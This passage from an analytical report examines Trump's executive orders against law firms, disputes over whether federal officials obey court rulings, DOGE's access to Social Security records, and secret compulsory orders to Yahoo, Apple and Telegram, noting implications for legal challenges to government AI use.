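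### Four firms sued and nine settled

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won permanent injunctions in May and June 2025. George W. Bush had appointed two of the four trial judges, Barack Obama one and Joe Biden one.

Nine firms made deals instead. Masnick's *paul weiss* (2026), a running commentary on the technology and law site Techdirt, lists them as Paul Weiss, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Skadden Arps, Willkie Farr, Milbank, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher and Cadwalader. Paul Weiss had received an order, and the other eight settled to avoid one. Together the nine promised $940 million of free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*.

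The $940 million pledged is less work than it sounds. At an illustrative $1,000 an hour, it buys 940,000 hours, or a little over 100,000 from each firm. In a firm of 2,000 lawyers, each would owe about 52 hours in total, roughly what the American Bar Association's model rules ask every lawyer to give in a single year. Masnick could not establish that much of the work had been done. The deals probably harmed the public more through the cases these firms then avoided, which the agreements did not need to mention.

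Trump withdrew the order against Paul Weiss a week after signing it, once the firm had promised $40 million of free legal work and changes to its policies. If its lawyers had endangered national secrets, free legal work would not have removed the danger. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic had the same flaw.

Settling may have been a sound choice for a single frightened firm. Its leaders had obligations to thousands of employees and to clients with trials under way, and in March 2025 nobody knew how the courts would rule. But each deal showed the White House that threats worked, and made it more tempting to threaten the next firm. Judge Howell doubted that the settling firms had gained much, because the published terms seemed to postpone the threat without removing it.

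### Howell's reasoning

In her judgment of 2 May 2025, she first considered whether she could hear the case. The government gave six reasons for dismissing it, most of them arguments that particular parts of the order had not yet hurt anybody. It said that the firm had not identified any government contract it stood to lose, and that the limits on access to buildings were not ready for review because agencies had not yet written their guidance. It also said that the order's opening section, which accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity", was only the president's opinion, which he was free to express.

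Howell rejected all six. The government's lawyer had weakened the last one by telling her that the opening section was a presidential "finding" from which the contracting and personnel sections followed. Officials were already turning the firm's lawyers away and clients had left, so the firm could show far more harm than the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could.

She then ruled for the firm on eight of its nine claims. The main claim was retaliation under the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show that it did something the amendment protects, that the government responded with a penalty severe enough to deter an ordinary person, and that the protected activity caused the penalty. Bringing lawsuits and representing political candidates are protected activities, and the loss of clients showed how severe the penalty was. Motive is usually hard to prove, but Trump had made about twenty hostile statements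 since 2016. At the signing he called the firm's conduct "weaponization against a political opponent".

Her other grounds each took up a different defect in the order:

- Making contractors reveal whom they hire as lawyers was compelled disclosure, which the First Amendment also limits.
- The order denied the firm equal protection. The government had cited its diversity programmes, including a rule that women, minority, LGBTQ+ and disabled lawyers make up at least 30% of the candidates for senior posts, but many other firms followed the same rule without losing access to federal buildings.
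- It interfered with the clients' right to counsel. A prosecutor in the Justice Department's criminal fraud section had cancelled a meeting with the firm's lawyers and cited the order as the reason.
- It denied due process, since Trump had condemned the firm without hearing it.
- It was too vague. Asked whether officials could still write to or telephone the firm's lawyers, the government's counsel could not say, because each agency head would decide.

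Howell did not decide the ninth claim, that Trump had usurped the role of the courts, because the firm had already won everything it asked for. This was sensible, but it left her ruling resting largely on evidence of Trump's motives. Her reasoning would be harder to use against a president who said less in public and made the same threats by telephone.

### The argument over who may know secrets

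The government appealed in all four cases. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the federal appeals court in Washington that it was dropping the appeals, but it changed its mind within days. The court let the department continue, and the department filed its brief on 6 March. The firms later cited the short-lived withdrawal in their briefs.

Abhishek Kambli, the Justice Department's lawyer, began by defending the president's right to speak. "Courts cannot tell the President what to say," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* (2026). That is true, and a president may call a law firm dishonest, but this does little to defend the parts of the order that cancelled contracts.

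The government's legal position is much stronger on security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive must judge whom to trust with secrets. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear constitutional claims from an FBI agent who had lost his clearance. There are good reasons for these rulings, since a judge cannot easily assess whether someone will leak, and trusting the wrong person may do damage that cannot be repaired.

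At the hearing on 14 May 2026, the government's lawyer said that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance whatever the reason, even if it was the holder's race or religion, or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). This follows from the government's argument, because if judges may never ask why a president revoked a clearance, they cannot catch even the worst reasons.

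Paul Clement, who was solicitor general (the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court) under George W. Bush, argued for the firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reports that in WilmerHale's brief, Clement described Trump's order against the firm as punishment "for representing clients and causes he dislikes". On this view, a court can find the order punitive without deciding whether any lawyer can keep a secret. Trump suspended the clearances of everyone at a firm, including reservists, without reviewing anyone individually, and he did so in a document full of complaints about the firm's clients.

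The government responded by asking the court to judge each section separately, so that some could survive if others fell. Clement wanted the judges to consider the order as a whole. The dispute matters because the clearance section looks like an ordinary, if sweeping, use of a power that courts seldom interfere with when it is read alone, but like one more penalty when it is read with the contracting section.

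A blanket suspension of security clearances does differ from an individual decision, but a president could get round the distinction by revoking clearances one person at a time. The court is considering such a case alongside the firms' appeals. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance after Trump named him personally, so the argument about blanket suspensions helps him less.

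Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, both appointed by Obama, heard the appeals with Neomi Rao, who four months later joined the majority against Anthropic. The panel pressed the government on how singling out firms for their clients could be consistent with the First Amendment, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Appeals court questions Trump executive orders targeting law firms*. After the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a ruling within weeks and described a dissent from Rao as the government's best hope. The firms were still waiting in late July, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. The injunctions protect the four firms in the meantime.

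If the government lost on everything except security clearances, the firms' ordinary business would suffer little. The loss of clearances would matter most in lawsuits about secret programmes. If an intelligence agency used an AI model to choose surveillance targets, the evidence would be classified, and a lawyer without a clearance could not read it. The president would then have a say in which lawyers could effectively challenge him.

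### The bar association's suit

Each injunction protects only the firm that won it. In June 2025 the American Bar Association, the main voluntary body for US lawyers, sued to stop the practice as a whole. It alleges that the orders and deals amount to a single policy of intimidation that violates the First Amendment and exceeds the president's powers. The government replied that the association had no standing to sue, because Trump had not sanctioned it and might never sanction its other members.

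Judge Amir Ali refused to dismiss the American Bar Association's suit on 31 March 2026. He found that the association had alleged much more than a vague policy because it described coordinated acts with "materially identical" sanctions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Bar Association v. Executive Office of the President*. He also accepted that it had plausibly alleged a chilling effect on speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA’s Trump ‘Law Firm Intimidation’ Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026). At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling does not prove that lawyers have held back.

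Proving this requires evidence, and the dispute over that evidence now involves the firms that settled. Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, negotiated the deals although he was not a government employee. The association asked for his communications. The Justice Department asked Ali to block the request, and on 1 July it subpoenaed 14 firms, including the nine that had settled and the four that had sued. It demanded their messages with Epshteyn and their records of the deals, and summoned their leaders to testify on 3 August, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. The department says that the association should get the information from its own members, not from a presidential adviser. Legal observers saw the subpoenas as pressure on the association to give up.

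Some of the firms that settled feared that resisting the subpoenas would bring the executive order they had made deals to avoid, according to a *New York Times* report that Masnick quotes. Howell's doubt about the deals looks justified so far. However, David Lat, a legal journalist, had said shortly before that things had not turned out so badly for these firms, and none of them has received a new order.

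The department has also tried more than once to remove Susman Godfrey as the association's counsel, arguing that the firm's lawyers may have to testify. Courts do restrict lawyers from acting as both advocate and witness in the same trial, so the objection has some basis. But Susman Godfrey is a potential witness only because Trump targeted it. If the argument succeeded, a government could get a firm disqualified by attacking it first.

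### Who takes the cases now

There is some evidence that large firms have stopped opposing the government, but it is thin. Lat reported that they were mostly missing from the lawsuits against Trump's policies, and Masnick repeats this without giving a figure. A good test would compare who represented the plaintiffs in all challenges to federal policy during comparable periods of Trump's two terms, separating the firms that settled from those that sued or were not targeted. A fall in large firms' involvement could still have other causes, such as firms disliking particular cases or plaintiffs preferring specialists. Refusals are even harder to count because firms rarely announce that they have turned down a client.

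The evidence for Perkins Coie's losses is stronger, because a partner gave it under oath, although the judge called the lost revenue "significant" without giving a total. The firm survived and has since merged with Ashurst, an international firm based in London, which probably would not have agreed if clients were still leaving in large numbers. Settling had drawbacks too. In May 2025 four prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. Cadwalader has since merged with Hogan Lovells, which had made no deal and says that Cadwalader's promises do not bind the merged firm.

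Small firms have taken up some of the work. They fear retribution less than some of the biggest firms do and have an outsize role in cases against the administration, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. A firm of twenty litigators, for example, may have no clients with federal contracts, so the threat that drove clients away from Perkins Coie would have little effect on it. Non-profits such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Democracy Forward bring many of the other cases. State attorneys general have salaried staff and their own right to sue when federal policy harms their states. In the appeal, 21 states backed the four firms.

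These substitutes do not fully replace the large firms, which can put dozens of lawyers on a case for years and read millions of documents, often for free. Small organisations relied on that help. Challenging an order that is unlawful on its face takes a few good lawyers a few weeks, but challenging an algorithm that an agency uses to flag people may need engineers, expert witnesses and a long fight over source code. If the big firms have withdrawn, challenges to such algorithms will suffer most.

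### Cummings's account and the four wins

In his work on democratic decline, Cummings treats lawyers as both targets of would-be autocrats and people those autocrats need. Autocratic legalism depends on having lawyers to draft and defend decrees, and too few lawyers to contest them. Attacks on firms can serve both needs by frightening opponents' counsel and perhaps pressing other lawyers into service. The deals fit this account well. Trump got promises of free work for causes he approved of, and Epshteyn reportedly tried to enlist the settling firms in trade negotiations.

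The four wins count against the bleaker reading, in which stopping firms from acting for a president's opponents disables the adversarial system. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties struck down every order that a firm challenged, and none of the four firms went quiet afterwards. Autocratic legalism relies on steps that courts will accept as lawful, but the first courts to review these orders rejected them. The firms also had wide support in the legal profession. Judge Howell received 22 briefs supporting Perkins Coie and one supporting the government, and 239 former judges backed the firms on appeal. Even the Washington Legal Foundation, which argues for business interests, told the appeals court that punishing lawyers for their clients was "economic poison".

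Yet Trump got much of what Cummings feared without winning in court. Eight firms settled without ever receiving an order, and the injunctions came too late to prevent their deals. Of the thirteen firms that sued or settled, nine settled, though judges found the threat unconstitutional every time it was challenged. Howell noted in a footnote that a court can review government action only when lawyers choose to challenge it. One small firm that filed a brief supporting Perkins Coie told her that even deciding whether to file one could end a career.

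## Whether the US government obeys court rulings against it

Anthropic and the four law firms won court orders requiring officials to stop. How much such an order helps depends on whether officials obey it and what the judge can do if they do not.

### What a judge can do to officials who disobey

Judges enforce their orders mainly through contempt of court, which can be civil or criminal. In civil contempt, a judge can fine an official for each day of delay, or jail them, until they obey. In early 2026 a Minnesota judge held a Justice Department lawyer in contempt because the government had not returned a released immigrant's identity documents. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so obeying later does not cancel the penalty. It requires proof that a particular person wilfully broke a clear order.

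Both civil and criminal contempt depend on the executive branch. The US Marshals Service, which carries out arrests ordered by judges, is part of the Justice Department. According to NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025), the marshals might refuse to act against officials if the president told them not to. The rules of civil procedure let a judge appoint someone else to carry out some orders, but this is largely untested against an unwilling administration. For criminal contempt, the judge must normally ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but can appoint an outside lawyer if it declines. The president can pardon anyone convicted, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied an order to stop detaining people merely on suspicion of being in the country illegally.

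Judges therefore rely mostly on milder measures, such as demanding progress reports, questioning officials under oath and threatening contempt. These measures work when a public finding of disobedience would embarrass or harm the officials involved.

### How often officials disobey

Counts of how often the US government has disobeyed court rulings since January 2025 range from 31 to 1,444, mainly because they count different things. The *Washington Post* used the broadest definition in July 2025, including refusals to comply as well as cases in which officials misstated facts, withheld documents or used procedural workarounds. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reported a stricter Associated Press count, which included a lawsuit only if a trial judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. It kept individual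 immigration petitions separate.

Two legal websites also track these habeas corpus petitions, in which a detained person asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), updated through 2026, collects cases in which courts voiced concern about non-compliance. Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* counts only cases in which a court ordered something specific and the government did not fully do it. Pompilio (2026), who maintains the Lawfare tracker, gives its latest total in *1,444 Cases*.

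Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, listed orders that the government had broken in his district. In New Jersey, Judge Michael Farbiarz made the Justice Department review its own record of obeying court orders, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises that review's findings.

| Who counted | Period | What counted as non-compliance | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
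| *Washington Post*, via NationofChange | January to July 2025 | Refusals, false statements, withheld documents, workarounds | 57 | 165 rulings against the government |
| Associated Press, via Thanawala | January 2025 to April 2026 | A judge ruled that officials were violating an order | 31 lawsuits | About 250 lawsuits in which courts blocked the government |
| Just Security | January 2025 to March 2026 | A court voiced concern, habeas cases excluded | 34 cases | No total given |
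| Just Security | January 2025 to June 2026 | The same, immigration habeas cases only | At least 740 cases | No total given |
| Pompilio | January 2025 to December 2026 | A specific order not fully followed, immigration habeas cases only | 1,444 cases | No total given |
| Judge Schiltz | To early 2026 | Individual orders broken, Minnesota only | 210 orders in 143 cases | No total given |
| Justice Department | From December 2025 | Violations it admitted, New Jersey only | 52 | 547 cases |

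The *Post* found problems in about a third of adverse rulings, while the Associated Press found them in about an eighth of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked the government. The Associated Press covered twice as long a period and still found fewer cases, so the gap comes from how each outlet defined a problem. Misleading a judge is serious, but it is a different offence from breaking an order, so the Associated Press's stricter count is the better guide to whether officials obey.

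New Jersey has the clearest rate for immigration cases, about one violation for every ten cases, though another judge there, Christine O'Hearn, later called the department's list incomplete. For Minnesota, *The secret habeas files* (2026), from the conservative Minnesota think tank American Experiment, reports nearly 1,300 habeas petitions filed in part of 2026. Schiltz's 143 cases equal roughly 11% of that number, although the two figures cover different periods. The measures with a denominator and a strict definition are all near one in ten.

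Better searching accounts for part of the growth in Lawfare's tracker from 300 cases in April to 1,444 in December, so the growth does not show that compliance collapsed. Four days after publishing the first list, Pompilio had found at least 56 more cases. The tracker's staff had used Claude to write programs that searched court records for likely cases, and then checked each one themselves.

Many violations look more like overload than defiance. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, found that the most common violation was failing to file a required document on time, sometimes by only an hour. Almost two thirds of their cases came from Minnesota, where the government had sent 3,000 immigration agents while its local legal office was short of staff. Other violations were much worse. The government released people late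 in 110 cases, and in eight it deported someone despite a judge's order not to. The staffing shortage is also a weak excuse, because the administration chose the size of the operation.

Pompilio and Wittes found that the government eventually complied in almost every case, typically after a follow-up order or a threat of contempt. Judge Schiltz summoned the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains immigrants, to explain one detention in person, and cancelled the hearing once the detainee was free. But judges seldom found contempt and usually did not identify who was responsible, so an official who ignored an order for a week risked little.

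Some of the New Jersey violations did not appear in the court files, and the judges would probably never have known of them if the department had not admitted them. Violations could be even harder to detect in cases about AI. A detainee's lawyer will notice if the government fails to release the detainee, but a claimant cannot see whether an agency has obeyed an order to delete a dataset or stop running a model on it.

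The counts also leave out cases where officials follow an order's wording but defeat its purpose. Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in order to get disaster money. The department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overruled him. Smith, a George W. Bush appointee, called this "ham-handed". In another case, a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from ending grants for mental health staff in schools. The department then limited the first payment to six months of funding, and school districts laid off staff because they could not count on the rest. In November 2026 the *Post* reported that the administration had repeatedly found ways to do what Trump wanted despite losing in court, according to Political Wire's *Trump Finds Ways Around Adverse Court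 Rulings* (2026).

Judges have responded by trusting the government less. American courts normally presume that officials have acted properly and given their real reasons, a doctrine called the presumption of regularity. Outside the habeas cases, Just Security lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges distrusted what the government told them. Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington, wrote that "high deference is out; trust, but verify is in." If more judges took that attitude, it would help people who challenge secret uses of AI, because the government holds nearly all the facts in such cases. But Faruqui is a junior judge, and the appeals court above him deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic a year later.

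### The inquiry into the deportation flights

The longest fight over contempt of court began on 15 March 2025. The administration was flying Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador, under a wartime law of 1798. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, blocked the transfers that evening and told the government's lawyer that any planes in the air must turn round. His written order, issued soon afterwards, barred the removals but did not mention planes. Hours later the administration handed over more than a hundred men, who spent four months in the prison and, their lawyers say, were regularly beaten there.

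The government maintains that it complied with the order "as it was best construed", which was also the legal advice it received at the time. According to an internal email quoted by Just Security, Emil Bove, then a senior Justice Department official, had advised the Department of Homeland Security that it could let the men off in El Salvador if their flights had left US airspace before the written order.

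In April 2025 the Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order because the men should have sued in Texas, where the government had been holding them. Officials could still be held in contempt for disobeying the order, since people must obey a court order until a court lifts it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Nine days later Boasberg found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt.

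The appeals court in Washington then delayed Boasberg's inquiry for more than a year. In August 2025 a panel threw out his finding. Katsas and Rao, who later formed the majority against Anthropic, outvoted Pillard. In November the full court left Boasberg free to continue. The government then named Kristi Noem, who was homeland security secretary at the time, as the official who had decided to hand the men over. Boasberg thought it too early to recommend prosecuting her and wanted to question two lawyers first: Drew Ensign, who had represented the government at the March hearing, and Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer who alleged that Bove had talked beforehand of defying the courts, which Bove denies. A panel paused the hearings in December 2025, and in April 2026 it voted two to one to order Boasberg to end the inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court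 shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration*.

Rao's opinion gave two main reasons. The first was that Boasberg's order did not mention transferring custody of the men to El Salvador, so it was too unclear to support a criminal charge, as Law & Crime reported. The second was that Noem had accepted responsibility, so any further questioning would intrude on national security decisions. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, writing that finding out whether there is evidence of contempt "is not a vindictive or retaliatory exercise", according to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*.

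Rao's point about clarity is persuasive, because nobody should be convicted for breaking an order that an honest person could read two ways, and the spoken and written versions of the order did differ. Her point about Noem is weaker. Criminal contempt depends on what the person knew, and what Noem knew depended on what her lawyers had told her. A finding that named only Noem would leave out the people who advised her that handing the men over was lawful.

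The full court agreed in June 2026 to rehear the case and heard three hours of argument on 29 September. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department called the inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile" and argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that he said Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and stop there. Pillard replied that the case was about whether courts are "at the mercy of the executive". Most of the judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026). The same court had already overturned a panel in another case, over the administration's attempt to take back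 $20 billion of clean-energy grants.

The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than twenty months after the flights, and no official has been penalized. Shumate's word "futile" is partly right, because a referral would go to the department whose lawyers are under suspicion, and Trump could pardon anyone an outside prosecutor convicted. The inquiry could still put sworn testimony on the public record, and a pardon would not erase it. It would also make government lawyers think harder before advising that an order does not apply.

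### How higher courts narrowed the remedies

Officials do not need to disobey an order that a higher court has narrowed. Until June 2025, a single trial judge could block a federal policy nationwide. That month, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue these nationwide injunctions. The case arose from Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. A judge can still give complete relief to the people who sued, but cannot protect everyone else merely because the policy is unlawful.

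The ruling had serious arguments behind it. Under the old practice, a policy's opponents could sue in several courts, and a single win was enough to block the policy everywhere. Opponents also picked friendly judges, which Democratic administrations had complained about too. The majority left class actions available, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Within two weeks of the ruling, a New Hampshire judge used one to block the citizenship order nationwide. The Court did not decide whether judges may still cancel a federal rule outright under the Administrative Procedure Act.

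These routes may work less well against an algorithm. To bring a class action, claimants must show that the group shares a legal question and that their own claims are typical of it. That is easy when one order deprives a whole class of babies of citizenship, but harder when a model gives each person a different score for undisclosed reasons. Suppose an agency's system wrongly flags 10,000 people, and 50 of them sue and win. Without a class action or a ruling against the system itself, the agency could comply with the court by correcting those 50 records and keep using the system on everyone else.

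The Supreme Court has also suspended many lower-court rulings through emergency orders, which it issues within weeks, after short written arguments and often with little or no explanation. The Trump administration has won most of its requests for these orders. In July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court said that lower courts should take such orders into account in similar cases, so one order can weaken claims in lawsuits that have not reached the Court.

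### The Social Security records

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, holds earnings histories, bank details and medical records for a large part of the population. In early 2025 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting project, got access to these records to look for fraud and modernise the agency's systems. Two unions and a retirees' group sued, relying on the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally lets an agency's staff see a personal record only if they need it for their duties.

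Ellen Hollander, a federal trial judge in Maryland, temporarily blocked DOGE's access on 20 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 17 April. DOGE staff could still use data stripped of identifying details once they had training and background checks, and could see particular people's records if they explained in writing why they needed them. The full federal appeals court for the region refused to suspend her order.

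On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in a short, unsigned order that let the DOGE team see the records "in order for those members to do their work". The order listed the usual factors for suspending a ruling but did not explain how they applied, and it did not decide whether the access was legal. The three liberal justices disagreed. Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a dissent, which Sonia Sotomayor joined, objecting that the government had not shown why it needed unrestricted access before the courts finished the case.

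The government had reasonable arguments. The DOGE staff worked within the agency, and a judge is badly placed to decide which employees need which files. But an emergency order should depend partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. Wrongly keeping Hollander's limits would have delayed DOGE's work by some months, whereas if the Court was wrong to lift them, no later ruling could guarantee that every copy of the records had been deleted.

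In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people into a cloud system without proper security checks. The agency said the data was safe. In January 2026 the Justice Department had to correct what it had told the courts, and disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. It also disclosed that one staff member had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, although it said it had seen no evidence that the group received any records.

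Governments want AI for work like combining these records, and Amodei feared that an "all lawful uses" clause would allow it. While the Supreme Court's order was in force, no injunction prevented DOGE from having the records. A developer that had accepted the clause would have struggled to refuse to process them on the grounds that doing so was unlawful, even though no court had made a final ruling that DOGE could have them.

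### How the government and its defenders see it

The White House says it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Some evidence supports this. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits the Associated Press identified, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's response to non-compliance, or both. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the Associated Press that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning", and that they would not keep winning if they were routinely defying orders.

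Two appeals courts have given some support to the government on immigration detention. In December 2025, Judge Sunshine Sykes in California ruled that the government could not hold immigrants without a chance of release on bond, and a Justice Department official told others that her ruling did not bind them. In March 2026, an appeals court found that she had probably gone too far in requiring bond hearings nationwide. That month, the appeals court covering Minnesota accepted the government's reading of the detention law. Until then, Minnesota judges had reportedly ruled for more than 90% of the detainees who petitioned them, so many of the orders that officials broke there relied on a reading of the law that the appeals court rejected.

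The government's wider complaint is that judges are taking over decisions that belong to an elected president, especially on immigration and foreign affairs. Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges who found violations in the 31 lawsuits, and Republican presidents appointed seven. That imbalance fits the complaint, but it may also reflect where opponents chose to sue. Schiltz, who made the longest list of any judge, is a Bush appointee.

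Winning on appeal does not excuse disobeying an order while it is in force. If it did, each official could ignore any ruling they expected to be overturned, and a person wrongly deported in the meantime could win their case without benefiting from it. Rewarding officials for disobedience also encourages them to disobey again. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the government resume deporting people to countries other than their own, although a judge had found that it violated his order in the same case. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of ignoring non-compliance. Some critics also blame trial judges. Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026) argues that these judges have the tools to respond and need to use them.

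In about seven in eight of the lawsuits where courts blocked the administration, they did not find that it had broken an order, so a company that wins an injunction can reasonably expect officials to follow it. But legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations in a full term under other recent presidents or in Trump's first term. Nobody seems to have searched earlier records as carefully, and the current administration has had more orders to break because it has faced more than 700 lawsuits. Those differences would have to be enormous, though, to explain the gap between a few violations in four years and 31 lawsuits with violations in 15 months, plus hundreds of immigration cases.

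## Secret and compulsory orders to technology companies: Yahoo, Apple and Telegram

Trump announced his measures against Anthropic and the law firms, so his targets could complain about them from the first day. A government can also compel a company in secret and forbid it to tell the public. It then doesn't need to bargain over contract terms the way the Pentagon did. Yahoo and Telegram each refused an order for access to their users' messages, and Apple resisted one order in the United States and another in Britain.

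| Company and country | Date of order | When the public learned of it | Ruling on whether it was lawful | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, US | 2007 | 2009, without Yahoo's name; 2013, with it | Secret courts upheld it, 2008 | Refused, then complied during its appeal |
| Apple, US | February 2016 | The same day | None, because the FBI withdrew | Refused |
| Apple, UK | January 2025 | February 2025, through a leak | None yet; trial expected in 2027 | Withdrew a security feature in Britain |
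| Telegram, Russia | July 2017 | By October 2017 | Russian courts upheld it, 2018; the European court found a breach of privacy, 2024 | Refused, and survived a ban |

### Yahoo's secret case

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the director of national intelligence and the attorney general order communications companies to help with surveillance of people believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to comply, and in November 2007 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to enforce the order, according to the director's office (ODNI). The court sits in secret, and the government is the only party in most of its cases.

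Yahoo could hire its own lawyers, but they had to argue without seeing much of the evidence. *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), by Yahoo's lawyers at ZwillGen, describes a classified appendix, much longer than the file the two sides shared, which they first read in August 2014. In 2008 the court had refused them even a summary. The appendix held the government's rules for handling Americans' data and an earlier ruling in which the same court had reviewed the procedures behind the order under one of the most deferential tests judges use. When the government assured the appeal judges that it kept no database of Americans' messages collected by accident, Yahoo could not check. The judges had the documents, but Yahoo's lawyers could not point out any errors in them because they had not read them.

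The government also argued that Yahoo had no standing to rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. The customers could not sue either, because they did not know about the order. Both courts ruled that Yahoo did have standing, and Congress wrote this rule into the law that replaced the Act. ZwillGen notes that in later cases such as *Clapper*, the government argued the opposite, that only the company could challenge such orders.

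The court ruled for the government on everything else on 25 April 2008. Four days later it let Yahoo's lawyers read the decision but not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, with a demand that Yahoo say the same day whether it would comply. When Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The appeal took another fifteen weeks. Fines at that rate would by then have passed $57 billion, more than the $44.6 billion Microsoft had offered for the whole company that February.

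The court refused the stay on 9 May. The director of national intelligence had told it that a delay could do the country great harm, in a declaration that Yahoo could not see. Yahoo then began to comply, so the court never had to impose the fines, and the surveillance was already running when the appeal court upheld the order on 22 August. The appeal judges accepted that surveillance for foreign intelligence needs no warrant when it targets foreign powers or their agents abroad. Yahoo did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

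The government then used the secret ruling to persuade other companies to hand over data, showing them documents from the case with the court's permission, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Those companies had not been able to argue the point themselves. The public got an edited opinion in January 2009, but Yahoo's name stayed hidden until 2013, The Intercept (2014) reported. Officials had originally told Yahoo's lawyers they would have to stay silent for 25 years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2014) unsealed the declassified record at Yahoo's request, six years after its ruling.

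The secret courts considered Yahoo's arguments and gave reasons, and Yahoo won a real victory on standing. Since 2015 the courts have also been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. But Yahoo had almost no leverage. It could not warn its customers or go to the press, and it could not afford to hold out until the appeal court ruled.

### Apple against the FBI, 2016

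Apple received an order that it was free to discuss publicly. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California told it to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino two months earlier. Apple would have had to write a version of its software without the features that prevent repeated passcode guesses. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers the day the order was issued. Apple hired a former solicitor general, Theodore Olson, and its rivals Google and Microsoft filed briefs in its support.

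Apple argued that Congress had never given judges such a power, and that making engineers write code was compelled speech. The government answered that it wanted one phone opened, under a warrant, in a mass murder case. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, it told the judge that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case, but no appeals court ruled, so it is still unsettled whether a US court can force a company to build a weaker version of its own product. The government also learned that it could avoid an unwelcome precedent by withdrawing.

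### The British notice

British law gives ministers this power expressly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must first approve. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice makes the company build and keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing its own encryption. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not disclose that the notice exists without the home secretary's permission. It can ask for an internal review and then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases.

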